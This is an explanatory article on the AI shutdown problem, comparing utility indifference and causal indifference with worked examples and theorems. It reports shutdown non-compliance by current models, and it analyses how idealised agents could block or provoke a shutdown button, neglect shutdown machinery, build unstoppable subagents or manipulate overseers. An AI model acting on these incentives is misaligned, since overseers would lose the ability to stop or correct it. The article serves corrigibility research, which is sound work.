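# Causal indifference and utility indifference as ways to make an AI accept shutdown and correction

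## What is the shutdown problem, and what would count as solving it?

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to design an AI agent that stops when its overseer tells it to, leaves the overseer free to decide whether to tell it, and does its job well the rest of the time. An agent here is a system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, and the overseer is whoever has the right to shut it down or correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set the problem out mathematically in *Corrigibility* (2015). They chose shutdown because it is the bluntest form of correction and simple enough to model. They did not expect anyone to fit real machines with the exact buttons in their model.

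Two proposals keep the agent's ordinary goal but change how it takes a shutdown request into account. Utility indifference adds a compensating amount to the agent's utility when a request comes, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing one. Causal indifference has the agent plan both for a request and for no request, while ignoring its own influence on which one comes. To judge either proposal, we need to know why an agent would resist shutdown and what it should do instead.

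### Why an agent would resist

The usual argument concerns agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. For each possible action, the agent averages these numbers, weighting each outcome by its probability given that action, and takes the action with the highest average. Even if survival is not itself a goal, for almost any task the outcomes in which the agent keeps running score higher than those in which it stops, because a stopped agent cannot finish the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An action that makes shutdown less likely therefore raises the average, and the agent will take it unless the action's other effects lower the average by more.

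The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. An agent that maximises U gives a low rating to futures in which it maximises something else. Soares and colleagues point out that this is true even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it the other goal.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a highly capable chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that the person never asks to stop, or it can let the person ask and then open a new chat window and continue.

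Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument shows only that survival helps with some goal an agent has, not that the agent is likely to seek survival. The agent may have other goals, such as respecting what people want, and a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm. The objection seems right as a criticism of predictions about how agents will behave, but it does less to weaken the case for designing a reliable shutdown. The overseer most needs shutdown to work when the agent's goals have come out wrong, and good goals cannot be the safeguard in that case.

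Current models sometimes keep working after a shutdown request. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents and developers at work. The models had a tool for checking that a request really came from the operator. Over 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on a set of software bug fixes, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded developer conversations. The highest overall failure rate for any model in any setting was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. No model complied in every scenario. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the request and found it genuine.

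Those figures fit the argument only loosely. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the setting, the model put the task ahead of the request. On the command-line tasks, a more common reason was suspicion that the request was fake. Biyani and colleagues also caution that a model's stated reason does not establish its motive. A language model that continues with a bug fix need not be maximising anything, whereas the theory that follows is about idealised maximisers.

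### Corrigibility, informally and formally

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they give four marks of such an agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least to notify the programmers of the breakage.
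4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

An agent could satisfy the second mark, and the minimal version of the first, by refraining from certain actions. The third requires it to act. A shutdown button can fail without any help from the agent, for example because a cable corrodes or an alarm goes to the phone of someone who has left the company. An agent with no motive to resist shutdown might ignore the corroded cable, and by the third mark it would not be corrigible. The fourth mark can also take effort, because it applies to everything the agent builds. If an agent stops on command but programs it launched keep running, the overseer has not really stopped it.

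The 2015 paper makes the problem tractable by reducing it to three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, that reveals which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂. It chooses a₂ to maximise a utility function U(a₁, o, a₂), and it chooses a₁ to maximise the expected value of U, taking into account how it will choose a₂. H=0 means that shutdown was requested, for example by pressing the button, and H=1 means that it was not.

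The programmers have two ingredients for building U. The task utility, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and they do not trust it, since it may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility, U_S, scores how well the agent shuts down. The paper simply assumes that someone can supply U_S, while admitting that this is hard: an agent halfway through putting up a building should perhaps not drop the controls of its cranes the moment the signal arrives. The combined function U should meet five desiderata:

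1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

This second list omits "repair or notify." It also narrows the fourth requirement from preserving the programmers' ability to shut the agent down to building only obedient subagents. The three-step model partly explains the omission. In that model, pressing the button and the agent observing the press are a single event, so every press reaches the agent and the button is never broken in a way the agent could repair.

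Much of the later literature does not use all four informal marks of corrigibility. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, defines corrigibility by the five desiderata, and Hudson measures a proposal against the same five. Thorstad quotes all four marks but treats repair and preservation as outside his scope. Carey and Everitt, by contrast, return to the four marks and place the third under obedience, which is one part of a standard they call shutdown instructability.

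Leaving out this criterion can have odd effects. Nayebi adds a separate term to the agent's utility for keeping the off switch usable, but the term penalises any change in the expected probability that the switch works, including an increase. Repairing a broken switch would therefore lower the agent's utility as much as breaking a working one. This problem does not arise in Nayebi's one-round game, because the assistant there has no repair action.

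### Why a fixed reward for shutting down fails

The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is to score the agent by U_N if no shutdown request comes and by U_S if one does, where U_S gives a fixed reward, c, for shutting down. The agent's incentives then depend on the size of c.

An agent sorts parcels in a warehouse, and an overseer can press a button to stop it. If the agent simply sorts, the chance of a press is 50%, and it gets a task utility of 10 if the button isn't pressed. The agent could instead spend time parking a pallet in front of the button, which lowers the chance of a press to 10% and its task utility to 9. Or it could stack parcels in a way that alarms the overseer, which raises the chance of a press to 90% and also lowers its task utility to 9. If the overseer presses the button, the agent shuts down and gets a utility of c.

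| First action | Task utility if no press | Chance of a press | Expected utility, c = 0 | Expected utility, c = 10 | Expected utility, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort normally | 10 | 50% | 5.0 | **10.0** | 15.0 |
| Block the button | 9 | 10% | **8.1** | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | **18.9** |

In the warehouse example, the agent blocks the button if it gets no reward for shutting down, and frightens the overseer into pressing it if the reward is 20. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Their Theorem 1 shows that whenever some costly action makes a press less likely, the agent prefers that action to behaving normally if the reward for shutdown is below a certain threshold. The threshold is u − (c × p)/d, where u is the task utility of the blocking action, c is the cost of blocking, p is the normal chance of no press, and d is the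 amount by which blocking raises that chance. In the warehouse, this is 9 − (1 × 0.5)/0.4, or 7.75. Theorem 2 shows that the agent prefers a costly action that makes a press more likely if the reward is above a second threshold, which is 10.25 in the warehouse. Provoking a press may be the more alarming failure, because an agent that cannot reach its own button can still do deliberate harm until somebody presses it.

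These results apply beyond shutdown buttons. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explainer, derives them from casino bets. A gambler with even chances of winning $100 or $10 gains by accepting a cut in the larger prize to $90 if its chance rises to 75%, because the average payout rises from $55 to $70. Anyone who faces two unequal payoffs will give up something to make the larger one more likely. Hudson describes the same pair of failures in a gridworld, a toy environment of tiles, where the agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. The agent detours to a button that disables requests if the designer penalises refusals, and doubles back to trigger requests if the designer rewards acceptance.

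Between 7.75 and 10.25, the warehouse agent neither blocks nor provokes a press. A designer could aim for this range, but its width depends on how much utility the agent loses by blocking or provoking. If the loss is 0.1 for each rather than 1, the range runs only from 9.775 to 10.025. As the loss falls towards zero, the range narrows to exactly 10, the task utility available without a press.

The right value of c also changes with circumstances. Suppose the designer sets c at 10 and the warehouse then wins a large contract, so that normal sorting is worth 30, or 29 after either manipulation. Blocking the button now has an expected utility of 27.1, compared with 20 for sorting normally. If instead the main conveyor breaks and normal sorting is worth only 2, provoking a press has an expected utility of 9.1, compared with 6 for carrying on. A number fixed in advance cannot account for these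 changes, so utility indifference replaces it with a compensating term that adjusts.

### The request in a causal diagram

The second and third desiderata rest on the words "prevent" and "cause", and later work makes those words precise with causal diagrams. A causal diagram has a node for each variable, and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. The agent sets the decision nodes and tries to make the utility nodes large, and every other node follows from its causes and from chance. Carey and Everitt build their version of the shutdown problem around one chain:

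first action (D₁) → request (H) → second action (D₂) → shutdown (S) → utility (U)

Here S=0 means that the agent and all its subagents have stopped. The chain separates the agent's decision to obey from the stop itself, so it can represent an agent that tries to obey at D₂ but fails because the subagents it built at D₁ ignore the order. The graph may also include other arrows, such as one from D₁ to S for the effect of those subagents, and one from H to S for an overseer who pulls the plug. Carey and Everitt define U as the human's utility, but to study the agent's motives, one replaces it with the agent's own utility.

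We can interpret "if no request comes" in two ways. Conditioning on H=1 keeps only the cases in which no request came. Intervening, written do(H=1), sets H to 1 in every case. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an intervention as replacing the rule that normally determines a variable with a constant, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes and leaves every other rule in place.

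Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use a garden example in *Causality* to show the difference between observing something and intervening to bring it about. A sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to turn green if the sprinkler is on, and has a 30% chance if it is off. Seeing green grass raises the probability that the sprinkler was on to about 59%, but painting the grass green leaves that probability at 30%.

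The shutdown case works the same way. Suppose the warehouse overseer presses the button exactly when a display reports a jammed conveyor, which happens on half of all days. Utility indifference conditions on H=1 (no press), which selects the days without a jam. Causal indifference instead intervenes with do(H=1), so the conveyor still jams on half of all days, but the overseer doesn't press the button when it does.

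The diagrams also give an exact meaning to "having a motive to influence the request". An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when it can influence that variable and doing so affects its utility. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains the test by imagining two copies of the agent's decision, one affecting the world only through that variable and the other through every other route. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility. In symbols, there is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, E[U_{X_d}] differs from E[U], given what the agent observes. U_{X_d} is the utility that results when X takes the value it would have had under another decision d, while everything else follows the actual decision.

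In the warehouse example with c = 0, the best action is to block the button, which gives an expected utility of 8.1. If blocking kept its task utility of 9 but the chance of a press returned to the normal 50%, expected utility would drop to 4.5. By this test, the agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the request. With c = 10, the best action is to sort normally, which gives an expected utility of 10, and changing only the chance of a press leaves that utility the same.

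Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Attendance lies on a path from that decision to the results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control it. Student illness also affects attendance, but the decision cannot influence illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to control it. In the shutdown chain, H lies on the path from D₁ to U.

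Two limits on this result affect everything built on it. Everitt and colleagues prove it for diagrams with a single decision. The shutdown chain has two, so applying the result means holding the second decision rule fixed or treating the whole policy as one choice. The definition also leaves out side effects, so an agent may have no incentive to influence a variable and still change it every time it acts.

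The request divides the chain into two parts. The upstream part determines whether a request is made. It includes the display that reports jams, whether the overseer is looking at it, and what the overseer believes about the agent. The downstream part turns a request into a full stop. It includes the wire from the button, the shutdown code, and the forklifts the agent has dispatched, which must also halt. Carey and Everitt's chatbot acts upstream when it keeps the person from wanting to leave, and downstream when it opens the new window.

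The third informal mark, repair or notify, applies to faults both upstream and downstream of H. A frozen display is an upstream fault that can leave a misbehaving agent running because no request comes. A cut wire is a downstream fault that can do the same because the request has no effect. A method that changes how the agent reasons about H may therefore give it a reason to repair one fault but not the other.

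## How does utility indifference work, and why does it neglect the shutdown mechanism?

Utility indifference adjusts the utility an agent gets from shutting down to match what it expects if it keeps running, so the agent gains nothing by making a press of the shutdown button more or less likely. The same adjustment removes any reason for the agent to care how well a shutdown would go.

### Armstrong's detonator

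The idea comes from *Utility indifference* (2010), a short technical report by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong imagines an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow it up at the first sign of defection. A very capable AI would deal with the explosives, the detonator or the person before defecting. But if it valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail.

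Armstrong points out that the designers can't directly set the utility of destruction equal to the utility of defection unless they know the utility of defection, and if they knew it, they would set it to zero instead. Utility indifference therefore has to work on a utility function too complicated for people to follow.

Armstrong's solution relies on a random event, X, such as a quantum measurement. If X=1 the explosives go off, and if X=0 they don't. The designers make X=1 very likely. They then group together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. Within a group, let U(E₁) be the average utility of the worlds where X=1, and U(E₀) the average where X=0. The designers leave the X=0 worlds alone and change the utility u of each X=1 world to:

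v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

The subtraction brings the average utility of the X=1 worlds to zero, and the addition then makes it equal to the average utility of the X=0 worlds. Armstrong proves that, before the measurement, an agent maximising v makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X=1.

Armstrong prefers a quantum event partly because its probability stays fixed and partly because the AI cannot predict the result. An AI that became certain of X=1 would have to average over X=0 worlds that have zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong also acknowledges that people probably can't sort possible worlds into the right groups, and that letting the AI do it would be risky. He expects that an AI that rewrites itself will keep the correction, but warns that this is not automatic.

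### The compensating term

Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, adapted the idea to the three-step shutdown model. They dropped the random event and applied the correction to the button press itself. They also let the shutdown utility, U_S, depend on the agent's first action as well as its last, so that U_S can penalise the agent for building an unstoppable successor.

Their combined utility function is:

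- U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does

The compensating term, f, has to make the two cases equally good in expectation, whatever first action the agent takes:

E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S + f(a₁) | press; a₁]

The vertical bar stands for conditioning. Since f depends only on the first action, it is a constant within the average on the right, and we can solve for it:

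f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first part is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would have expected without a press, which removes its motive to prevent one. The second part is a penalty equal to the utility it expects from shutting down, which removes its motive to cause a press.

In the warehouse example, suppose that shutting down has a utility of 4 before f is added. Sorting normally is worth 10 without a press, so f is 6 and the total with a press is 4 + 6 = 10. Blocking the button is worth 9 without a press, so f is 5 and the total with a press is 9. The same goes for provoking a press. The agent therefore sorts normally. If shutting down had a utility of 0 or 20, f would change to match and the totals would stay the same.

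We can calculate f even though its definition looks circular. The expected utilities in it depend on the agent's second action, which the agent picks to maximise U, and U contains f. But by the time the agent picks that action, a₁ is in the past and f(a₁) is a fixed number. Adding it to every option doesn't change which option is best, so after a press the agent picks the action with the highest U_S. We can therefore work out the second action first, then f, and finally the best first action.

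With more steps, the agent needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) develops a version of utility indifference for agents that act over many steps.

### What the agent does before and after a press

Three theorems describe the resulting agent. Theorem 3 shows that once the agent observes a press, it acts exactly like a maximiser of U_S. This follows from the circularity argument and satisfies the first desideratum, obedience.

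Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Write v_N(a₁) for E[U_N | no press; a₁], the task utility the agent expects if no press comes, and let p be the chance of a press after a₁. Then:

E[U; a₁] = (1 − p) × v_N(a₁) + p × (E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁))

The last bracket equals v_N(a₁) by the definition of f, so both cases are worth v_N(a₁), and so is the total. The chance of a press no longer appears in the formula, so the agent ranks its first actions by v_N alone. It won't give up any task utility just to change that chance.

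Theorem 5 restates this as a claim about belief. When choosing its first action, the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser of U_N that believes the shutdown button will not be pressed. If the button is not pressed, the agent continues to maximise U_N. In one sense this satisfies the fifth desideratum, that the agent should do its job normally the rest of the time.

However, this pretended belief affects more than how the agent treats the button. In the warehouse where every jam leads to a button press, the agent plans as if the conveyor never jams, so it won't spend anything on a spare belt.

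### Why the agent lets the shutdown mechanism decay

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) acknowledges that an indifferent AI has no reason to protect the button's setup and might dismantle it for raw materials. It concludes that designers must combine indifference with more active measures.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small incentive is enough to make this neglect matter. In Carey's game, an AI system has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, the faulty system acts in a way that loses the human 50 units unless the human can stop it. The human can stop it only in one state, where shutting down gives the system the same reward it would otherwise have expected from there. If avoiding that state slightly reduces the system's reward, the system enters it and obeys, and the human comes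 out ahead on average. If avoiding the state slightly increases the reward, for example because the button's hardware has another use, the system avoids it, and no strategy gives the human a positive expected return.

Carey calls this a very naive form of indifference, but by Theorem 4 the compensating term gives the same result, because the system always prefers an action that earns slightly more task utility. Carey also considers giving the system the utility it would get by avoiding shutdown altogether. That would often leave it exactly indifferent between its options, so its choice would be undefined.

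Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a construction project in which the agent is about to write the software that will run all the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but that would take extra time and computing power. Even if U_S heavily penalizes a shutdown in which the machines keep going, the agent won't give up any task utility to make them stoppable.

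Suppose that stoppable machines cost the agent 1 unit of task utility, and that a shutdown with unstoppable machines has a U_S of −1,000:

| | Stoppable machines | Unstoppable machines |
|---|---|---|
| Task utility if no press | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility if press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensating term f | 99 − 0 = 99 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Total if press | 99 | **100** |

The agent builds the unstoppable machines, and it expects to be better off for doing so even if the shutdown button is pressed. Theorem 6 generalizes this. If one action is better for the task by ε and worse for shutdown by δ, the agent takes it, however small ε is and however large δ is. The same applies whenever the agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code.

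The compensation causes the agent to neglect the shutdown mechanism. The penalty subtracts the shutdown utility the agent expects, so when the agent makes a future shutdown 1,000 units worse, the penalty shrinks by 1,000 units and cancels the harm. The bonus also rises by the one unit of task utility that the agent saved.

*Utility indifference*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, derives the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function" from this failure. An agent that takes account of how its compensating term will change acts as though U_S didn't matter, and if it can modify itself, it will not keep its shutdown function. An agent that ignores these changes would disapprove of its own future versions, because they would use a different compensating term.

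The penalty makes the agent neglect its machines, but it also stops the agent from trying to influence whether the button is pressed. If the designers dropped the penalty and kept the bonus, the expected utility of a first action would be v_N plus the chance of a press times the expected shutdown utility. With a 50% chance of a press, stoppable machines would be worth 99 and unstoppable ones −400, so the agent would build the stoppable ones. But an agent that already had unstoppable machines would gain 10 units for every percentage point it took off the chance of a press, so it would start trying to prevent one.

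Soares and colleagues see the failure as a sign of tension between the fourth desideratum, building only obedient subagents, and the fifth, otherwise maximising U_N. A pure maximiser of U_N that expects no button press would build the unstoppable machines, so any agent that imitates it exactly must do the same. Somebody has to decide how much task utility the agent should give up to keep its machines stoppable. An unlimited amount is a bad answer, because the agent might then spend enormous resources checking and rechecking that it can shut down.

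The paper suggests that perhaps no simple combination of U_N and U_S in this form can satisfy all five desiderata. Nayebi later proved that no single reward function can satisfy them across a certain class of problems. In these problems, the agent can switch itself off and earn nothing from then on, or rewire its rewards to a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. Because the agent earns nothing while off, the proof applies less directly to an agent that is compensated for stopping.

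Carey and Everitt identify another gap in their review of the method. A utility-indifferent agent need not make sure it receives the correct instruction in the first place.

### Managing the news

A stranger fault is that the agent can still gain by changing *when* the press happens, even though, by Theorem 4, it won't give anything up to change the chance of a press.

Soares and colleagues give an example with a fair coin. The agent's task utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the agent can't affect the coin. The agent can either watch or build a small arm that presses the agent's shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

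If the agent watches, a press is independent of the coin. Half of the cases without a press are heads, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, every tails leads to a press. All of the cases without a press are then heads, so building the arm is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, and the agent builds it.

The coin still lands tails half the time, but the arm then presses the button. The agent's compensation is based on the cases without a press, which are now all heads, so the agent gets as much utility from tails as from heads. It would give up some task utility to build the arm, since building it is better than watching as long as heads is still worth more than 5.

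Conversely, if someone has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent will want to remove it. These incentives could be disastrous in practice. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive whenever its task goes badly, so that people shut it down. If people tend to stop the agent when it gets something that the flawed U_N rates very highly, the agent has a motive to change those people. These incentives violate the second and third desiderata, even though Theorem 4 seems at first to guarantee both.

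Carey and Everitt report that indifference methods remove the instrumental control incentive on the request, but the coin is a counterexample for this version. Suppose that without the arm, a press would come at random half the time. If the press followed that random pattern while the arm and its compensation stayed in place, the agent would get 10 when there was a press and an average of 5 from the coin when there wasn't. Its expected utility would fall from 10 to 7.5, so by definition it does have an instrumental control incentive on the request.

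Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what it would be evidence for. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". For example, someone might avoid the doctor so as not to hear a diagnosis, even though this doesn't make them healthier. Similarly, building the arm makes "no press" better evidence of heads without making heads more likely.

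Another case from Arbital shows that conditioning can cause the problem without any compensation. An AI always puts 75% of the weight on its normal utility given no press, and 25% on its shutdown utility given a press. An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The AI takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The impact now falls entirely in the part with 25% of the weight, so the AI acts as if it had cut the danger from 99% to 25%. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this fault. If the agent in the earlier case imposes "no press" by intervention, the coin's probability stays at 50% and the agent gains nothing from the arm.

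### Does Armstrong's own version avoid these problems?

Soares and colleagues end their discussion of the heavy machinery by commenting on Armstrong's version of indifference, then forthcoming in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. They write that it averts this failure, but that the agent still acts as if it had incorrect beliefs and so takes bad gambles. Armstrong's paper supports the second claim, but not the claim that his version averts the failure.

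The paper keeps the random event from 2010. A shutdown signal travels along a wire, and a random event on the wire almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it. The paper then extends the method to any change of goal from u to v. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes, apart from a constant carried over from earlier changes:

v − E(v | signal gets through) + E(u | signal blocked)

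This formula has the same negative sign as f. If v is the shutdown utility, unstoppable machines again make shutdown 1,000 units worse and shrink the penalty by 1,000 units, so the agent still builds them to save 1 unit of task utility. Armstrong concedes in a footnote that the agent might not preserve the machinery for updating its values and could create subagents without it. The paper suggests that a "small tweak" may solve this, but doesn't say what the tweak is.

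The random event does help with the coin. If the agent builds its arm and the coin lands tails, the arm sends a signal. The agent's compensation then depends on cases where someone sent a signal and the wire blocked it. The coin is still tails in those cases, so the compensation is 0. The arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. This works as long as the agent can't influence the event on the wire. The remark by Soares and colleagues would be right about the coin, but they made it about the heavy machinery.

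The second half of the remark is correct, and Armstrong says much the same. The agent behaves as if the signal can never get through. Suppose a press is coming and the wire blocks one signal in a million. The agent would accept a bet in which it gains 1 unit if the wire blocks the signal and loses 1,000 units if the signal gets through, because the compensation cancels the loss. Armstrong originally chose to change the AI's values partly because giving a superintelligence false beliefs could have unpredictable effects. The agent's beliefs do stay accurate under this approach, but it doesn't act on them.

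One of Armstrong's lemmas shows that this can disrupt ordinary planning. An agent can gain 5 units now or 6 units tomorrow, but not both, and it knows that its goal will change tonight. It waits, but by tomorrow it no longer wants the 6 units, so it gets neither. Armstrong also notes that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in future for a tiny gain now. He calls this a feature of the setup, because indifference requires it, but grants that it may be undesirable.

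### Three goals for indifference methods

By 2017 there were several such methods, and Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, sorted them by what they are meant to achieve:

1. **Event-dependent rewards:** the agent's reward depends on some event, but the agent has no motive to change the probability of that event.
2. **Effective disbelief:** the agent acts as if some event could never happen.
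3. **Seamless transition:** the agent switches from one reward function to another and is indifferent to the switch beforehand.

The running example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door, it gives wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink. Later, it earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the guests are underage, the robot judges age correctly from appearance two times out of three, and staff check the IDs of 1% of guests. The robot expects a reward of about 0.50 per guest if it gives out wristbands honestly and 0.99 if it gives one to everyone, so it gives one to everyone.

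One way to make the drinks reward event-dependent is to base it on whether the guest *would* have a wristband if the robot always checked IDs. The robot can't influence that, so it has no reason to cheat. But this approach doesn't suit a shutdown button, because the overseer needs to control the agent through what actually happens.

For effective disbelief, Armstrong and O'Rourke give the agent a constant reward whenever the unwanted event happens. If a coin landing heads always brings the same reward, the agent may as well bet everything on tails, at any odds. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if the event were impossible, provided the event is "unriggable", meaning the agent can't affect its probability. The two versions of indifference treat the coin example differently because of this condition. Armstrong's agent disbelieves in an event on a wire that it can't touch, but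 the agent in *Corrigibility* can arrange the button press it disbelieves in.

Seamless transition comes closest to shutdown. The agent maximises a reward R up to time t and a different reward, R′, afterwards. At the switch it receives a corrective reward:

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the agent could have expected under the old reward, R, and V(R′) is what it expects under the new one, R′. This correction has the same bonus and penalty as f. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ after it. With this correction, the concert robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and then serves whoever is wearing one.

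They also admit that C is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. They suggest subtracting (1 − ε) × V(R′), for some small ε, instead of the full V(R′). They expect that this would make C more stable and that the agent would probably still behave as they proved.

The same change, applied to a shutdown button, would give the agent a small stake in shutting down well. With ε at 0.01 and a 50% chance of a press, the stoppable machines are worth 99 units and the unstoppable ones 95, so the agent builds the stoppable ones. But an agent that already has unstoppable machines now gains 0.1 units for each percentage point by which it lowers the chance of a press. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't face this problem because their switch happens at a set time, whereas the agent can influence whether a shutdown request comes.

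Armstrong and O'Rourke hope that later work will go beyond indifference to corrigibility, with agents that actively help people guide them towards better rewards. A forum post, *Learning values versus indifference*, compares an indifferent agent with one that is uncertain about its values and learns them from people. The learning agent has an incentive to preserve the process that teaches it, but also to manipulate what it learns. The indifferent agent accepts any change, but has no incentive to preserve the process that delivers the change.

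## How does causal indifference work, and which influence does it ignore?

Causal indifference has an agent plan both for a shutdown request and for no request. It drops the compensating term that led the utility-indifferent agent to neglect its shutdown mechanism. The agent no longer gains by building an arm that presses its shutdown button if a coin lands tails, and it has a reason to build machines that stop on command. However, it plans as if a shutdown request had nothing to do with what the overseer sees or thinks.

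### Planning as if the request were fixed

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might prevent managing the news, but left the details to later work. In an online discussion, readers of the paper built on this suggestion. They proposed that the agent choose its first action as if the probability of the button being pressed were fixed, whatever the agent did. The agent would then check the button, and shut down if it had been pressed or carry on if it hadn't.

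Turning this into a formula takes some care. One version from the discussion works like this:

- If nobody presses the button, the agent gets its actual task utility, plus the shutdown utility it would expect under do(press).
- If somebody presses it, the agent gets its actual shutdown utility, plus the task utility it would expect under do(no press).

The coin example shows that the agent can still gain from the arm under this scheme. With the arm in place, nobody presses on heads and the agent gets 10. On tails, the arm presses and the agent gets the task utility it would have expected before the toss, which is 5. If shutting down is equally good either way, the arm is therefore worth 7.5 on average, compared with 5 for watching. The agent gains by choosing which outcomes count as "no press". To prevent this, it has to rank its first actions using interventions alone.

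### Taylor's die

Carey and Everitt credit this method to the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor. An early version appears in Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalises an idea of Chris Olah's. The motivating example is an AI that maximises a reward signal produced by a computer program. The designers want the AI to earn reward in the intended way and to ignore anything it could gain by rewriting the program.

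Taylor's formula uses two copies of the agent's decision rule. One copy determines what happens to the program, and the other determines everything else. The agent looks for improvements to the second copy while holding the first fixed. A rule is optimal if, when both copies use it, no change to the second copy alone would be an improvement.

For a shutdown button, this means that the agent weights "press" and "no press" by their actual probabilities, which depend on the rule it ends up with. This circularity can rule out any fixed choice. Suppose the overseer presses the button exactly when the agent works. Working is worth 10 without a press and 0 with one, and shutting down at once is worth 10 with a press and 0 without. An agent that always works is certain to face a press, so it would do better to shut down, but if it always shuts down, it never faces a press and would do better to work.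 The only stable rule is to choose between the two at random, with equal chances. Taylor shows that a stable rule always exists, but the only solution to a small game in the post is also a random mixture.

Taylor's next construction avoids the circularity by fixing the weights in advance. A hidden three-sided die controls the button:

- With a tiny probability, ε, a hidden mechanism jams the button, so it stays up however hard anyone pushes.
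- With the same tiny probability, a hidden mechanism pushes the button down by itself.
- The rest of the time, the button works normally.

The agent can see whether the button goes down, but it never sees the die. Its utility is q × U_N if the die jams the button and (1 − q) × U_S if the die presses it, where the designers choose q between 0 and 1. If the button works normally, the agent's utility is zero whatever it does.

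The agent therefore ranks its plans by the two rare cases alone, and in those cases nothing it does can affect the button. Its expected utility is ε times:

q × E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press)]

Since ε multiplies everything, its size doesn't affect the agent's choices. The die is a physical way to carry out the two interventions.

This agent obeys a real request even though it cares only about fake ones, which a die produces. When the overseer presses the button and it goes down, the agent knows that the die almost certainly did nothing, but it has nothing to gain or lose in that case. It therefore acts as if the die pressed the button, which is the only case that both matters to it and fits what it sees, and maximises U_S. If the button stays up, the same reasoning leads it to maximise U_N.

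Until it sees whether the button has been pressed, the agent maximises the weighted average of the two utilities. It will try to gather resources that are useful either way and put off important decisions until it knows which utility to pursue.

Carey and Everitt named the method causal indifference. Their version drops the die and gives both cases equal weight. The agent picks the policy π, covering both its first and second actions, that maximises:

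E^π[U_N | do(H=1)] + E^π[U_S | do(H=0)]

Equal weights don't restrict the designers, because doubling U_S has the same effect as doubling its weight.

### Path-specific objectives

Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective, under which an agent counts some of the ways its actions affect the outcome and ignores others. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give the general definition in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They start from parts of the world they call delicate, meaning that rewards for them are hard to specify and deliberately manipulating them can easily do harm.

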